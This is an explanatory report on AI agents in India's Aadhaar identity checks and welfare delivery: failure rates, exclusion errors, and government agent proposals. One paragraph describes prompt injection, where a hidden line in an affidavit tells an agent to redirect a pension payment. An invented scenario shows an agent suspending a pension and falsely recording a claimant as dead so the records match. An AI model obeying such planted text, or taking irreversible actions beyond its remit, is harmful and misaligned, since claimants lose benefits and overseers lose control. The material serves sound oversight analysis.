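# AI agents in national digital identity and welfare systems: the risks and the oversight required

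## How identity checks decide who receives a benefit

A national digital identity system gives each resident a number linked to a record, usually with a photograph, fingerprints and an address, so that offices and companies can check electronically that people are who they claim to be. The largest is India's Aadhaar, run by the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which began enrolling people in 2010. Indian officials rely on it, often every month, to decide whether a family can collect its subsidised grain and to send pensions and wages to the right bank accounts. Officials and researchers now propose that AI agents, meaning software that plans and carries out steps in other computer systems, do part of this work for either the state or the claimant. These agents would have to work with the existing registers, machines and office routines.

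Most Indians encounter these checks when they collect food rations. Under the National Food Security Act of 2013, the Public Distribution System supplies grain through some 550,000 "fair price shops". About 205 million ration cards cover around 800 million people, according to PRS's *Standing Committee Report Summary*, an account of a parliamentary report of July 2026. A household in the poorest category may collect 35 kg a month, whatever its size. Other eligible households, which the law calls "priority households", may collect 5 kg per person a month. The grain has been free since January 2023, and the government has approved free supply until 2029, according to PRS's *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*. The grain is an entitlement, meaning that people who meet the conditions have a legal right to it.

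Aadhaar is used for much more than food benefits. About 1.34 billion people held a live number in March 2026, and more than 3,100 benefit transfer schemes used the system, according to the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026). Biometric Update's *India is leading example of digital infrastructure, IMF says* gives a higher figure, 1.44 billion, for numbers issued; the difference presumably includes people who have died. UIDAI handled 27.07 billion checks in the financial year 2024–25, or about 74 million a day. By September 2026 its chairman, Neelkantha Mishra, put the number at about 100 million a day and said the agency was preparing for 250 to 300 million, according to Business Standard's *Aadhaar prepares to scale authentications to 300 million a day* (2026).

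UIDAI cannot tell how many of those checks concern welfare, because banks and telecom companies also use Aadhaar and the agency does not record what each check is for. For food rations, one successful check per ration card per month would come to roughly 7 million checks a day. If one card in a hundred fails in a given month, that affects two million households.

### Identity and eligibility

Identification means establishing which person on a register someone is. Authentication is the narrower task of checking a person's claim to be a particular cardholder, using a fingerprint, iris scan, face or one-time code. Eligibility is whether the person meets the conditions for the benefit. According to Libtech India's *Training Module on the Public Distribution System (PDS)* (2024), a household in the eastern state of Jharkhand cannot receive subsidised grain if it owns, for example, a four-wheeled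 vehicle or more than five acres of irrigated land. A fingerprint check does not establish whether a household owns either.

An exclusion error denies a benefit to someone who is entitled to it, while an inclusion error gives a benefit to someone who is not entitled to it or does not exist. For example, a landless farm labourer in Jharkhand may be wrongly excluded because her fingertips are so worn that the machine at the shop cannot match them. She goes home without grain even though nobody has questioned her eligibility. Her neighbour may have lost his entitlement when he bought a car two years ago, but if nobody has updated his card, he could still collect 25 kg for his family of five. This is an inclusion error even though the machine correctly authenticated him.

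Official practice tends to blur this distinction, especially in e-KYC (electronic "know your customer"). The Department of Food and Public Distribution's *E-KYC Process* (2024) defines this as a biometric check followed by a comparison of the person's Aadhaar details with those on the ration card. The procedure tests identity and whether the records match, yet the department also credits it with removing "ineligible" cardholders. When the central government announced that it would disable 15.8 million "inactive" ration cards from October 2026, it gave households three months to verify their eligibility through e-KYC, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026). The neighbour with the car would pass this check, while the labourer might fail it. And if "inactive" means that nobody has lately collected grain on the card, a household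 whose biometric checks have failed month after month looks the same in the register as one that has moved to another city.

### From enrolment to reconciliation

A ration depends on six steps, and no single office answers for all of them.

| Step | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | A person gives biometrics and personal details and receives an Aadhaar number | UIDAI |
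| Seeding | The state links that number to the person's entry in the ration register | State food department |
| Eligibility decision | Officials accept or reject the household | State government, under a ceiling that the central government sets |
| Authentication | The shop's machine sends a fingerprint or code, and UIDAI's system returns the result | The agency running the scheme asks; UIDAI answers |
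| Delivery | The dealer hands over the grain | The dealer, under state supervision; the centre supplies the state |
| Reconciliation | The state compares the dealer's stock with the recorded collections | State food department |

The parliamentary committee counted 99.8% of ration cards and 99.3% of beneficiaries as linked to Aadhaar, which still leaves more than five million people without a link. In Jharkhand, new applicants must upload a copy of their Aadhaar card, so the number is on file from the start. The state linked older ration cards in a drive in 2016–17. Rechecking beneficiaries through e-KYC has been slower than linking them. In Punjab, about 2.07 million of 15.17 million beneficiaries, roughly one in seven, had yet to complete e-KYC in December 2025, according to the Department of Food and Public Distribution's *Aadhaar Based e-KYC* (2025).

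Officials still decide eligibility by reading files. In Jharkhand, a household applies on the state's web portal, alone or with help from a local service centre. An officer at the block (a subdivision of the district) reviews the documents and marks the application approved, rejected or pending, and a district officer then does the same. Each officer must enter a one-time code sent to their own registered phone, which ties every decision to a particular post. The criteria for priority households differ by state, while the central government defines the poorest category.

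The law also limits coverage to about 813.5 million people, a number based on the 2011 census. The food department will not revise it until the results of the next census, due in 2027, are published. A family can therefore meet every condition and still be left off the list, and better fingerprint readers would not help it. In 2020, Jharkhand created a state-funded "green card" for people whom the national quota had left out.

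An organization that wants to authenticate people through Aadhaar must register with UIDAI as a user agency. It must keep logs of its checks for two years and then archive them for five, and the cardholder may ask to see them, according to the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026). Since UIDAI does not know the purpose of a check, it cannot tell a failed attempt to open a bank account from a failed attempt to collect rice. Anyone who wants to know how many people lost a ration must ask the agency that runs the scheme or the people themselves.

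A ration shop's records for one month affect its grain supply in a later month. The Food Corporation of India, a central agency, buys and stores the grain, and the state moves it to the shops. In Jharkhand, the state sets each district's monthly quota, the district supply officer works out each dealer's share, and the dealer learns the amount by text message. The news site Scroll.in reported that every few months a state food department compares what it allocated with what the biometric records show the dealer gave out. Machines that work offline upload their records at the end of the month. Scroll.in also found dealers manipulating the records, so matching figures are weak evidence that people received the grain.

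Pensions, wages and other cash benefits follow a similar path, with a bank account in place of the shop. The agency running the scheme links the claimant's Aadhaar number to an account, and the payment goes through the Public Financial Management System, a central platform that such transfers have had to use since 2014. Reconciliation covers payments instead of sacks. If the link is wrong, the money fails to arrive, without the face-to-face exchange that would take place at a shop counter.

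### One monthly collection

Preeti Mudliar, who has studied ration shops in rural Rajasthan for about a decade, describes an ordinary visit to one in *Authenticating Welfare Efficiency* (2026). Someone from the household brings the ration card, which lists every member of the family. The dealer connects the point-of-sale machine to the internet, types in the card number and selects the visitor from the list. The visitor then puts a finger on the scanner. If the print matches the one in the Aadhaar database, the machine releases the household's grain for the month.

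Under a 2017 central notification, any household member who meets the identification requirement may collect the whole household's ration, even if others in the family do not yet have an Aadhaar number, according to the Department of Food and Public Distribution's *Aadhaar Based Biometric Authentication in PDS* (2018). Mudliar found that many farming households send a child to the shop because children's fingerprints are less worn, and the child misses school to go.

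If the fingerprint does not match, the person can make up to three attempts in all. After that, they can wait several hours, sometimes a day, and try again, or use a one-time code. The code goes to the mobile number registered with Aadhaar, and the dealer enters it into the machine. This works if the family has a phone, has kept the number active, has told UIDAI of any change, and can reach whoever is carrying the phone (often the main earner, who is out at work). If both the fingerprint and the code fail, Mudliar reports, the household cannot receive its grain.

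The Ministry of Electronics and IT told parliament in March 2026 that, under the Aadhaar Act of 2016, nobody may deny an eligible person a benefit because they have no number or because authentication failed, and officials must accept other means of identification. The ministry was stating a legal duty and Mudliar was describing what happens at the counter, so both accounts can be true. Meeting that duty in practice requires a fallback, another way to receive the benefit when the digital check fails, and fallbacks vary a good deal by place. Delhi decided in 2021 to let a cardholder nominate someone else registered at the same shop to collect their rations, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric hardware failures prompt Delhi government to change rations collection rules*. Kushinagar, a district in Uttar Pradesh, did not begin offering one-time codes to elderly cardholders whose biometrics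 fail until October 2026, as the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026) reported.

Stock reconciliation may partly explain why dealers turn people away when the law says to serve them. Suppose a dealer gives 25 kg to a woman whose fingerprint failed. Unless the state has provided a way to record an exception, his books will show that he still has that 25 kg, and his next allocation may be short by the same amount. He avoids that risk if he sends her away. This is an inference from how the stock accounts work, not a finding from the field.

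### Why governments tied benefits to identity

Dealers can profit by stealing grain that they are supposed to give away or sell far below the market price. With paper registers, they could record sales to people who never came or never existed, then sell the grain on the open market. A study by ICRIER, an Indian economic research institute, estimated that 47% of the grain that left government stores in 2011–12 did not reach the intended households. Its estimate for 2022–23 was 28%. The food department disputes the later figure, saying that grain leaving the stores includes stock in transit and reserves that shops were not yet meant to hand out. Even if the figure is accurate, the fall cannot be attributed to Aadhaar alone, since states were also computerising their supply chains in those years. PRS also counts grain as leakage when it misses its target because the system excluded a beneficiary,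 so identity checks that turn beneficiaries away can add to the leakage they are meant to reduce.

Identity checks also target invented and duplicate beneficiaries. If each person has one number and each ration entry needs a number, a dealer cannot easily list the same person twice or make up a family. States removed about 58.7 million ration cards between 2013 and 2024, according to the Department of Food and Public Distribution's *Digitization of PDS* (2025). The total includes fakes, but also people who had died or moved away for good and households that no longer qualified, and it depends on the states having judged each case correctly. The removals did not necessarily save money. A government finance commission looked at 27.5 million deletions in 2021 and found no effect on overall spending because new eligible families had taken the places, which is arguably a better result than a saving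 for people waiting outside the quota.

People without a passport or driving licence may struggle to prove their identity to officials who don't know them. The ministry argues that Aadhaar gives them an identity that any scheme, bank or phone company can verify. The number of basic bank accounts under the government's programme for people without one rose from 147 million in 2015 to 577 million in March 2026, though Aadhaar was not the only cause. The benefit to migrants is clearer. A labourer from Jharkhand can now draw a ration in any state while family members at home collect the rest on the same card, which the old paper lists did not allow.

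There are good reasons for Aadhaar's identity checks, and critics weaken their case when they dismiss them. But the checks prevent some problems better than others. A fingerprint makes it harder for a dealer to invent a customer, but it doesn't verify how much grain the customer receives, so a dealer can still hand over 20 kg and record 25. Nor does it stop people who don't qualify from receiving benefits under their own names. PRS cites estimates that inclusion errors of this broad kind rose from 29% to 37% between 2004–05 and 2011–12, partly because people who were no longer poor kept their cards. Stricter checks can also exclude people who do qualify. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports that in large experiments in India, such checks reduced corruption, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some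 point.

### How an AI agent differs from a rule or a score

Most of the software described so far follows fixed rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict the result. For example, the machine stops accepting fingerprints for some hours after three failed attempts. A model that only gives a score or a match is less transparent but just as limited in what it does. Aadhaar's face authentication, for instance, uses machine learning only to compare a live face with the stored record. The central food department's "Rightful Targeting Dashboard" flags suspect ration records, but state officials check them in the field and decide whether to keep or delete them. An AI agent, by contrast, receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it. An agent told to clear a district's list of flagged cards might look up each household in the vehicle register, compare two spellings of a name, send a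 message to the phone number on file, wait a week and, if it received no reply, mark the card as suspended. It would choose these steps itself, and might choose different ones for the next household. The same flexibility could help a claimant, whose own agent might notice the misspelt name and file the correction. Mishra expects that people may delegate authentication itself to agents, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents'*. But suspending the card is an adverse action, the term for any step that delays, reduces, suspends or ends a benefit. A wrong score does no harm until a person or a program acts on it, and an agent with permission to change the register can do so within seconds of getting the score.

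## Listing what the agent would be allowed to do

Whether an agent is safe to connect to a benefit register depends first on what it is allowed to do there. Governments use "agent" for both chatbots that answer tax questions and programs that pay bills unprompted. Anyone judging a proposal therefore needs a list of each action the agent could take, in which system, and on whose instruction. Press releases are a poor substitute because they tend to describe what ministers hope the software will do in a few years.

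### Proposals in India

In India, the ideas have so far appeared mostly in forecasts and white papers. Mishra, UIDAI's chairman, made his forecast about delegated authentication at a fintech conference, looking three years ahead. But the product Mishra launched that day, Kanchwala reported, was a software kit that lets other organisations build Aadhaar face authentication into their own apps.

An agent cannot supply a pensioner's face, so for a face check it could at most start the process and pass on the result. It could enter a one-time code for her, but then the code would no longer show that she was holding the phone. Jitendra Gupta of the finance app Jupiter, who sat on the same panel, suggested a narrower kind of delegation, in which an agent checking its owner into a hotel would have permission to share only an address and a photo. An auditor can test a permission written this way.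 IIT Madras' *Semantic Electronic Trust Utility* (2026) proposes a way to bind agents to such policies.

Other proposals would give agents much more to do. Jayant Sinha, in *Agents for every citizen* (2025), called for every Indian to have a safe and reliable agent that helps them manage information and navigate services. Doot (Hindi for "messenger"), a white paper, describes an agent that each citizen would own and that would run on Aadhaar and India's other public digital systems. Ramesh Raskar, an MIT professor, illustrated the idea with a 70-year-old woman in rural Bihar who wants to visit the Kumbh Mela, a vast Hindu pilgrimage. Her agent would arrange travel, suitable food and a bed by dealing with the agents of vendors and institutions.

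Raskar and several senior Maharashtra officials have also written a plan for the pilgrimage itself. *AI Agents for Kumbh Mela* (Dhavse, Gedam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a voice agent for every registered pilgrim at the 2027 gathering in Nashik. The agent would speak more than 20 languages, work on smartphones, basic phones and kiosks, and handle tasks including identity and payments. Raskar and his colleagues plan to try it first with 10,000 people at colleges in Nashik, who will presumably be younger and more used to phones than the woman from Bihar.

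Anuradha Sajjanhar (2026), in *AI Agents and the Next Layer of India's Digital Infrastructure*, objects to the whole approach. She argues that India's existing systems made citizens verifiable, and that a personal agent would make them "delegable", meaning that software would represent them in dealings with the state. Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing plausible but false statements. While a model only assists, the user approves the final action, so it remains clear who is accountable. Once the model acts as a proxy and settles questions such as eligibility, its false statements become part of its actions on the user's behalf. Sajjanhar also argues that an agent gives people access without power, because designers choose what it optimises and citizens gain no more say over the identity system.

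Sajjanhar's point about hallucination applies to some actions much more than others. Drafting a form that someone reads back to the pensioner before it is submitted is still the kind of assistance she considers tolerable. Her point about power doesn't depend on mistakes, because even an agent that never erred could not change a rule that blocks a payment over a misspelt name. She also fears the loss of the negotiation and disagreement through which people contest decisions. That seems less persuasive for a ration queue, where families already send a child and the fingerprint scanner leaves no room for negotiation.

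### What government agents elsewhere may do

Diia.AI is an assistant inside Diia, Ukraine's state portal and app for public services. At its launch, the office of the President of Ukraine said that it finds services, checks data in state registers and advises on paperwork. It gives guidance on more than 150 services, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*, but it can complete only a few. According to the OECD's catalogue entry *Diia.AI* (2026), someone who asks for an income certificate receives it in their personal account.

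Since May 2026, the assistant has also issued residency certificates for adults and children in the mobile app, according to *Diia.AI on mobile* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2026). It notifies drivers of traffic fines and sends them a payment link. The ministry is still testing the assistant while the public uses it. None of these services decides whether a person receives a benefit, though a wrong figure on an income certificate could affect a later claim.

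The UK government has described agents that would do much more than its current software. Its *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* suggested in August 2025 that agents could soon fill in forms, complete applications and book appointments, with a possible national rollout from late 2027. Two days later the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a more limited tender, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), for a companion that gives people tailored guidance, starting with those entering or returning to work. DSIT chose the AI company Anthropic to help build it.

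According to the Government Digital Service (GDS) roadmap, the first pilot looked at how an assistant could help 16- to 24-year-olds explore careers and take a next step such as applying for an apprenticeship. In *Design patterns for AI-guided service journeys*, Rodger describes a prototype that asks people in that age group about their situation, then generates career suggestions and a step-by-step plan.

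A separate product, GOV.UK Chat, has been open to users of the government's app since March 2026 and officially launched in May. It answers questions from official guidance and links to the source. According to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), it does not offer advice and filters out any personal information that users type. It therefore cannot look into anyone's claim. GDS plans to add "agentic answers" in March 2027, meaning software that works through several steps to give a fuller reply. This would not in itself give the software any power over a person's record.

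The United Arab Emirates has set the broadest target. Its prime minister wants half of government sectors and services to move to agentic AI within two years "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt it. The first four agents have more modest tasks. They support procurement teams, help verify data in tax audits, find information for customer service staff and manage IT support, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*.

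The country's agents for residents can do more. Abu Dhabi's service app, TAMM, has a function called AutoGov that renews licences, pays utility bills and books routine medical appointments, according to the emirate's Department of Government Enablement (2025). Users set their preferences once, and AutoGov can then act without further requests, according to the public-service network Apolitical.

The UAE's national assistant, mira, will be available from March 2027, starting with services that include residency, identity documents and passport renewals. It will use information that agencies already hold, and prepare and present documents for the user, according to Saseendran (2026), in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*. An inventory would need to record whether mira only submits applications for identity documents or also has a part in approving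 them, which the launch announcement does not specify.

None of these official descriptions gives an agent the power to refuse, suspend or end a benefit. The UAE's target of autonomous decision-making could include such decisions, but the agents that governments have described in detail mostly retrieve information, explain things, submit applications and make payments.

### Whose agent it is

A state-side agent works for the authority, for example by checking renewals, while a citizen-side agent works for the claimant, for example by filing an appeal. The UAE's tax audit agent is clearly state-side. Diia.AI and mira are harder to place, because the state runs them but they act at the citizen's request.

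Suppose a pensioner mentions to such an assistant that her son has begun sending her money. An assistant that works for her should explain whether the money affects her claim and what she has to report, while one that works for the pension office might pass the information on immediately. An official can find out whom the assistant works for by asking who can change its instructions, who sees the conversations, and whether it would help her appeal against the ministry that runs it. If it would not help her appeal, the ministry should tell her that she is talking to the authority.

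### One pension renewal

An invented case makes the possible actions easier to compare. Savitri Devi is 74 and lives in a village in Jharkhand. She draws an old-age pension, which in this imagined scheme she must renew once a year by showing that she is alive through a face check on a phone. If her renewal doesn't arrive by the deadline, the payments stop.

This year the face check fails. Her name is "Savitri" in the pension register but "Sabitri" in her Aadhaar record, because two clerks spelled it differently in Roman letters. A village official who knew her would sort this out quickly. An agent at the pension office would have a failed face check and a mismatched name, and it might find much the same if someone were trying to collect a dead woman's pension.

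### A ladder of actions

The ladder below sorts the actions an agent could take in Savitri's case into eight steps. It was devised for this reference and does not come from a statute or technical standard. The grades are judgements about how easily someone could reverse each action and how soon harm would follow.

| Action | In Savitri's case | Can someone reverse it? | How soon harm follows |
|---|---|---|---|
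| Read | Looks up her pension and identity records | Not if the data leaks | At once after a leak, though she may not notice |
| Explain | Tells her why the renewal failed and what to do | Yes, if she learns in time that the answer was wrong | When she misses a deadline or gives up |
| Fill in | Drafts the renewal or a name correction | Yes, until someone sends it | None before it goes |
| Submit | Sends the form to the pension office | Partly; she may have to file a correction and wait | Days or weeks |
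| Recommend | Advises an official to approve, reject or investigate | Yes, if the official really checks | When the official acts on it |
| Grant | Renews the pension | Mostly, but reclaiming money can cause hardship | Often months later, with a demand for repayment |
| Take adverse action | Suspends the pension | The office can repay the money but cannot undo the missed meals | By the next payment date |
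| Alter an identity record | Changes her name or records her as dead | Only in part, once other systems have copied the change | From the next check to years later |

The order is rough, and even the lower steps can cause harm. DSIT's *AI Insights Integrated Agents* puts data leakage first among the department's main concerns about agents that connect systems, and an agent needs only read permission to leak data. A wrong explanation can also do lasting damage and leave little trace. If an agent wrongly tells Savitri that she no longer qualifies and she doesn't apply, the office has issued no refusal for her to appeal against.

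Granting a benefit ranks below adverse action because a mistaken payment usually harms the state less than a missed payment harms a pensioner. This reasoning is weaker when a scheme has a fixed number of places, as India's food ration scheme does, because giving a place to someone who doesn't qualify may keep out someone who does.

Changing an identity record comes last because so many other decisions depend on it. An agent could fix the mismatch between Savitri's Aadhaar record and the pension register by changing "Sabitri" to "Savitri" in the Aadhaar record. But if her bank and ration card both have "Sabitri", that change would create two new mismatches. Correcting the pension register would also fix the original mismatch, and would be safer.

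On this ladder, GOV.UK Chat only explains. The UAE's tax audit agent reads records and supports the auditors, who make the decisions. AutoGov submits applications and spends the user's money. Diia.AI reads registers and issues certificates, which is a kind of granting, though it grants only documents.

An inventory has to be more exact than the ladder. An entry such as "assists with renewals" is too vague because it could cover six of the eight steps. A usable entry would state that the agent may read the pension entry of a person whose renewal is due, may draft one correction for an official to approve, and may not change payment status. An auditor should then compare the entry with what the agent's login allows, because an agent whose login can edit the payment field can change payment status even if the policy forbids it.

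### What an agent adds to older automation

An agent can link many steps across different offices. *Using agentic AI to curate tasks for users* (Kowalczyk) describes a test agent given a map of government services and told to choose those that fit the user's current goal. For someone who has just moved house, the designers imagine it updating the address across government, then offering related tasks such as registering for council tax. This could save a person from telling five offices the same thing. But if the agent mistook a month's stay with their daughter for a move, it would send all five the wrong address just as quickly.

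When a conventional program cannot match a face, it shows an error and stops, but an agent may try something else. The GOV.UK team has experimented with an agent that plans, acts, reviews the result and adapts. Kowalczyk writes in *Actions, skills and modes* that designers of this kind of agent work largely by setting constraints. After Savitri's failed check, such an agent might offer her a one-time code or start looking for evidence that she has died. Its designers may not have planned for either response, so they need to decide in advance which alternatives it may use.

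Agents also read letters, scanned documents and messages, some from people who would profit by misleading the office. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents as text, and it does not reliably keep them apart. A middleman could add a line in tiny print to an affidavit, telling the agent to pay the pension into a different account. This is called prompt injection, and *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, a position paper on giving agents explicit authority, lists it among the main risks. A program that takes only a date and a reference number from fixed fields would ignore the extra line.

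A faulty rule gives the wrong result in every case it covers, as has happened in earlier automated welfare decisions. But such a rule normally stays within the agency that wrote it, while several ministries, a bank and a claimant's own assistant could all run on the same commercial model. Diia.AI, for instance, runs on Google's Gemini. If one widely used model tends to treat "Savitri" and "Sabitri" as two people, the pension office's agent might reject a claimant whose records contain both spellings, and her own assistant might tell her that the office was right.

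Agents can also cause harm together even when each seems to work properly alone. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) use scenarios to explore this in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, including one about "implicit social scoring" in social welfare. They constructed the scenario to identify risks, so it shows how such scoring might arise but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

### Finding people and helping them claim

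The same abilities could help people the present system fails. For example, an agent working for the state could review India's "inactive" ration cards before anyone disables them. Using the scheme's logs of attempted checks, it could find households that had tried to collect grain and failed, call them in their own language, and give an official a list of those who still need a visit. It would need permission to read, explain and recommend, but not to cancel cards.

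A citizen-side agent could help with claims that people abandon or never think of making. In Kowalczyk's test environment, useful behaviours included asking whether a birth has been registered before offering child support, and mentioning housing benefit to someone who asked only about council housing. After a death in the family, the agent could bring forward the applications for financial support, since the money takes time to arrive. GDS's *How might AI agents make work visible?* suggests that an agent that understands a whole process could also warn people when they have missed a step. Savitri, for example, might benefit more from a warning two months before the deadline than from a well-argued appeal after it.

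People also need to stay in control of an agent that helps them. In *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems*, Downs reports on interviews with carers, advisers, teachers and charity workers about how they act for others. The researchers concluded that an agent should keep planning separate from doing, state the limits of what it can do, and allow for several people being involved. For example, Savitri's granddaughter might read the draft correction to her before either of them lets the agent send it.

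There is little evidence yet on how large these benefits would be. Rodger reports "very positive" first signals from young people who tried the careers prototype, which is encouraging but weak evidence of how pensioners would respond. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement reports more than 1.9 million service cases completed through conversational AI and 92.5% user satisfaction with TAMM. Those figures show that an assistant can handle routine business at scale, but not how many people received a benefit they would otherwise have missed. The satisfaction score may also leave out people who never managed to use the app.

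### Two ways the renewal could go

Suppose the pension office gives a state-side agent the goal of completing all renewals due this month. The agent can read the registers, contact claimants, suspend payments and update shared records.

In the helpful case, the agent sees that the face check has failed and that the two names differ by one letter, but that the date of birth, address and bank account match. It phones Savitri, explains the problem in Hindi and asks whether a village official could visit to confirm that she is alive. It drafts a correction to the pension register and recommends that the office keep paying her until the visit. An official approves both, and she receives her next payment on time.

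In the harmful case, the agent starts from the same records. It asks for another face check, which also fails, and texts the number on file, but Savitri's grandson has that phone and is working in another state. After a week without a reply, the agent searches the death register and finds a Sabitri Devi of about the same age in the same district. It treats the two women as the same person and suspends Savitri's pension. It then marks her as dead in the shared record so that the registers match, and another agency uses that record to remove her from her ration card. She learns of this when she goes to the bank.

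Taking away the agent's power to suspend payments and alter shared records would prevent the worst of this, but she could still lose her pension. Under the scheme's rules, payments stop if no renewal arrives by the deadline, so they would also stop if the agent left her case marked "pending". The inventory therefore needs to list what happens to the claimant when the agent does nothing.

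## Measuring how often identity checks turn away entitled people

In the invented renewal, Savitri's face check failed before the agent did anything. A real agent would also start from the results of scanners, phones and old photographs, errors included. Anyone thinking of connecting an agent to a benefit register therefore needs to know how often the existing checks turn away entitled people. Indian sources report failure rates from under 1% to almost half, and much of the difference arises because they count different things.

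### Attempts, people and missed benefits

| What to count | Out of what | Who could count it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | All attempts in the period | UIDAI, or the agency running the scheme |
| People who fail every attempt | People who tried at least once | The agency running the scheme, if it groups its log by person |
| People who go without the benefit | Everyone entitled to it that month, including those who never tried | Someone who asks the households |

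The farm labourer with worn fingertips shows how these counts can differ. In January the scanner rejects her twice and accepts her on the third try, which makes two failed attempts and no missed ration. In February it rejects her three times, but her husband is at home with the phone, so she gets the grain with a one-time code. In March he is away, and she goes home with nothing. In April she stays in the fields rather than lose another day's wages. The log for April has no failed attempts from her, although her family has again gone without grain.

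If the number of failed attempts falls, the scanners may have improved or people may have stopped trying. An agent that reads only the log could not tell which.

### Two districts with the same average

Indian commentators often quote a failure rate of 6.5%. Suppose that 6.5% of first attempts fail and that each person may try three times. If every attempt were independent and everyone had the same odds of failing, 0.065 × 0.065 × 0.065, or about 0.03%, of people would fail all three. In a hypothetical district where a million people come to the shops each month, about 275 would need some other way to get their grain, and village officials could probably deal with them by hand.

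In a second district, 5% of people have badly worn fingers and fail 90% of the time, while everyone else fails 2.1% of the time. The average failure rate is still 6.5%, because 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.021 ≈ 0.065. But the share who fail three times is 0.05 × 0.90³ + 0.95 × 0.021³, or 3.6%. That is more than 36,000 people a month, about 130 times as many as in the first district, and nearly all of them have worn fingers.

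They would also be largely the same people each month. Someone in the 5% would, on average, fail all three attempts in almost nine months of the year. She would have a 39% chance of failing every attempt in any given three-month period, which could put her household's card on a list of "inactive" cards unless a fallback had worked.

The second district's log would also show a different failure rate, about 13% of all attempts rather than 6.5%, because people who fail try again, so those with worn fingers make more of the attempts. If the agency counted a person as a success whenever any attempt worked, it would report a 3.6% failure rate. UIDAI appears to prefer a count of this kind, which gives a lower failure rate. Biometric Update reported that UIDAI's chief executive, while giving the Supreme Court a success rate of 88% for government services, said that several attempts on one day can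 count as a success.

The difference matters for software that looks for fraud. Suppose one visitor in a thousand is an impostor and always fails. In the first district, about one in five of the people who fail three times would be genuine, so three failures would be fairly good grounds for suspicion. In the second district, 97% of them would be genuine, so an agent that had learned in the first district to treat repeated failure as a sign of fraud would be wrong about almost everyone it flagged.

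Real failures do seem to cluster. UIDAI tested fingerprint checks on about 50,000 people and reported in March 2012 that, within three attempts, it could authenticate 96.5% of them with their best finger and 99.3% with two fingers, according to The Statesman. If attempts were independent, a 3.5% failure rate after three tries would mean each try failed about a third of the time. Everyday checks fail much less often than that, even though UIDAI ran the trial under controlled conditions. The comparison is rough because the devices and people were different, but the gap is hard to reconcile with independent attempts.

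Slides on Aadhaar's accuracy, hosted by the American standards institute NIST, give a false rejection rate below 2.5% for one-finger checks, but only "for 98.2% of population". The remaining 1.8% would be about 24 million of today's Aadhaar holders. The slides called for adding iris checks to include more people. *Modernisation of Public Distribution System* (Joseph, 2026) reports that the parliamentary committee that reviewed the ration system in July 2026 named elderly people and manual labourers as groups that keep failing the checks.

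### Where the 6.5% comes from

Policy Circle's 2026 article *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* reports that 20.3 million of about 312 million biometric attempts fail each month. It adds that these failures affect more people than live in Delhi and Mumbai combined. That comparison counts each failed attempt as a separate person, so the labourer who was rejected three times in February would be counted three times.

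The volumes are also doubtful. The article gives about 96 million biometric checks a day, and at that rate India would reach 312 million in a little over three days. It also gives 2.5 billion transactions a month, which is much closer to the official total for November 2025. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *UIDAI records 231 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in November* (2025) puts that total at 2.31 billion, including checks by one-time code. For face checks, Policy Circle gives 15 million in September 2025, while Digital India's *Aadhaar Face Authentication hits all time high of 19.36 Cr transactions* gives 193.6 million for July 2025.

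The 20.3 million looks like the result of a multiplication, since 6.5% of 312 million is 20.28 million. The rate probably goes back to a reply to parliament, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Failure Rate of Biometric Authentication* (2018). A member had asked for failure rates by state and year. The minister replied that UIDAI keeps no figures by state, and gave the share of biometric checks that produced a match:

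| Year | Matched | Not matched |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| 2014 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 2015 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 2016 | 91.1% | 8.9% |
| 2017 | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| 2018, to the end of March | 93.5% | 6.5% |

The 6.5% failure rate is more than eight years old, comes from a single quarter, and covers banks and phone companies as well as ration shops. The rate nearly doubled between 2014 and 2015 and then fell again, so Policy Circle is wrong to call it "unchanged in over a decade". Multiplying 6.5% by the 2.31 billion checks of November 2025 would give 150 million failures, which is as unreliable as the 20.3 million figure.

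The minister also objected to the word "failure". He argued that a "No" from UIDAI means that the submitted information did not match, which could be because of an impostor, a badly placed finger or a mistyped number. His objection is reasonable, since the check is meant to turn away impostors. But the figures also omit some real failures. When a shop has no internet connection, its request may never reach UIDAI, so the customer can be turned away without being counted as a "No".

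Later questions in parliament produced less information. In July 2022 a member asked what the government was doing about a failure rate of "over eighteen per cent". The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's reply, *Failure of Biometric Authentication* (2022), describes operator training and iris devices but does not confirm the figure or give another. In August 2025 a member asked whether anyone had surveyed how many genuine beneficiaries lose benefits because a biometric check fails. The ministry's reply, *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025), lists other ways to authenticate and mentions no survey. UIDAI's *Authentication Dashboard* (2026) publishes the number of transactions. The national auditor, the CAG, had already found that UIDAI had no system for analysing the causes of authentication errors.

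An official deciding about an agent today should not use 6.5% as an estimate of anything. It is good enough for a worked example.

### Why UIDAI cannot count denied benefits

UIDAI does not record what each identity check is for, so even with perfect records of every "No", it could not count how many people missed a meal. The Ministry of Electronics and IT calls this design "purpose-agnostic", and there is a decent privacy argument for it, because a central record of every purpose would show when each resident collected grain, drew a pension, opened a bank account or bought a SIM card.

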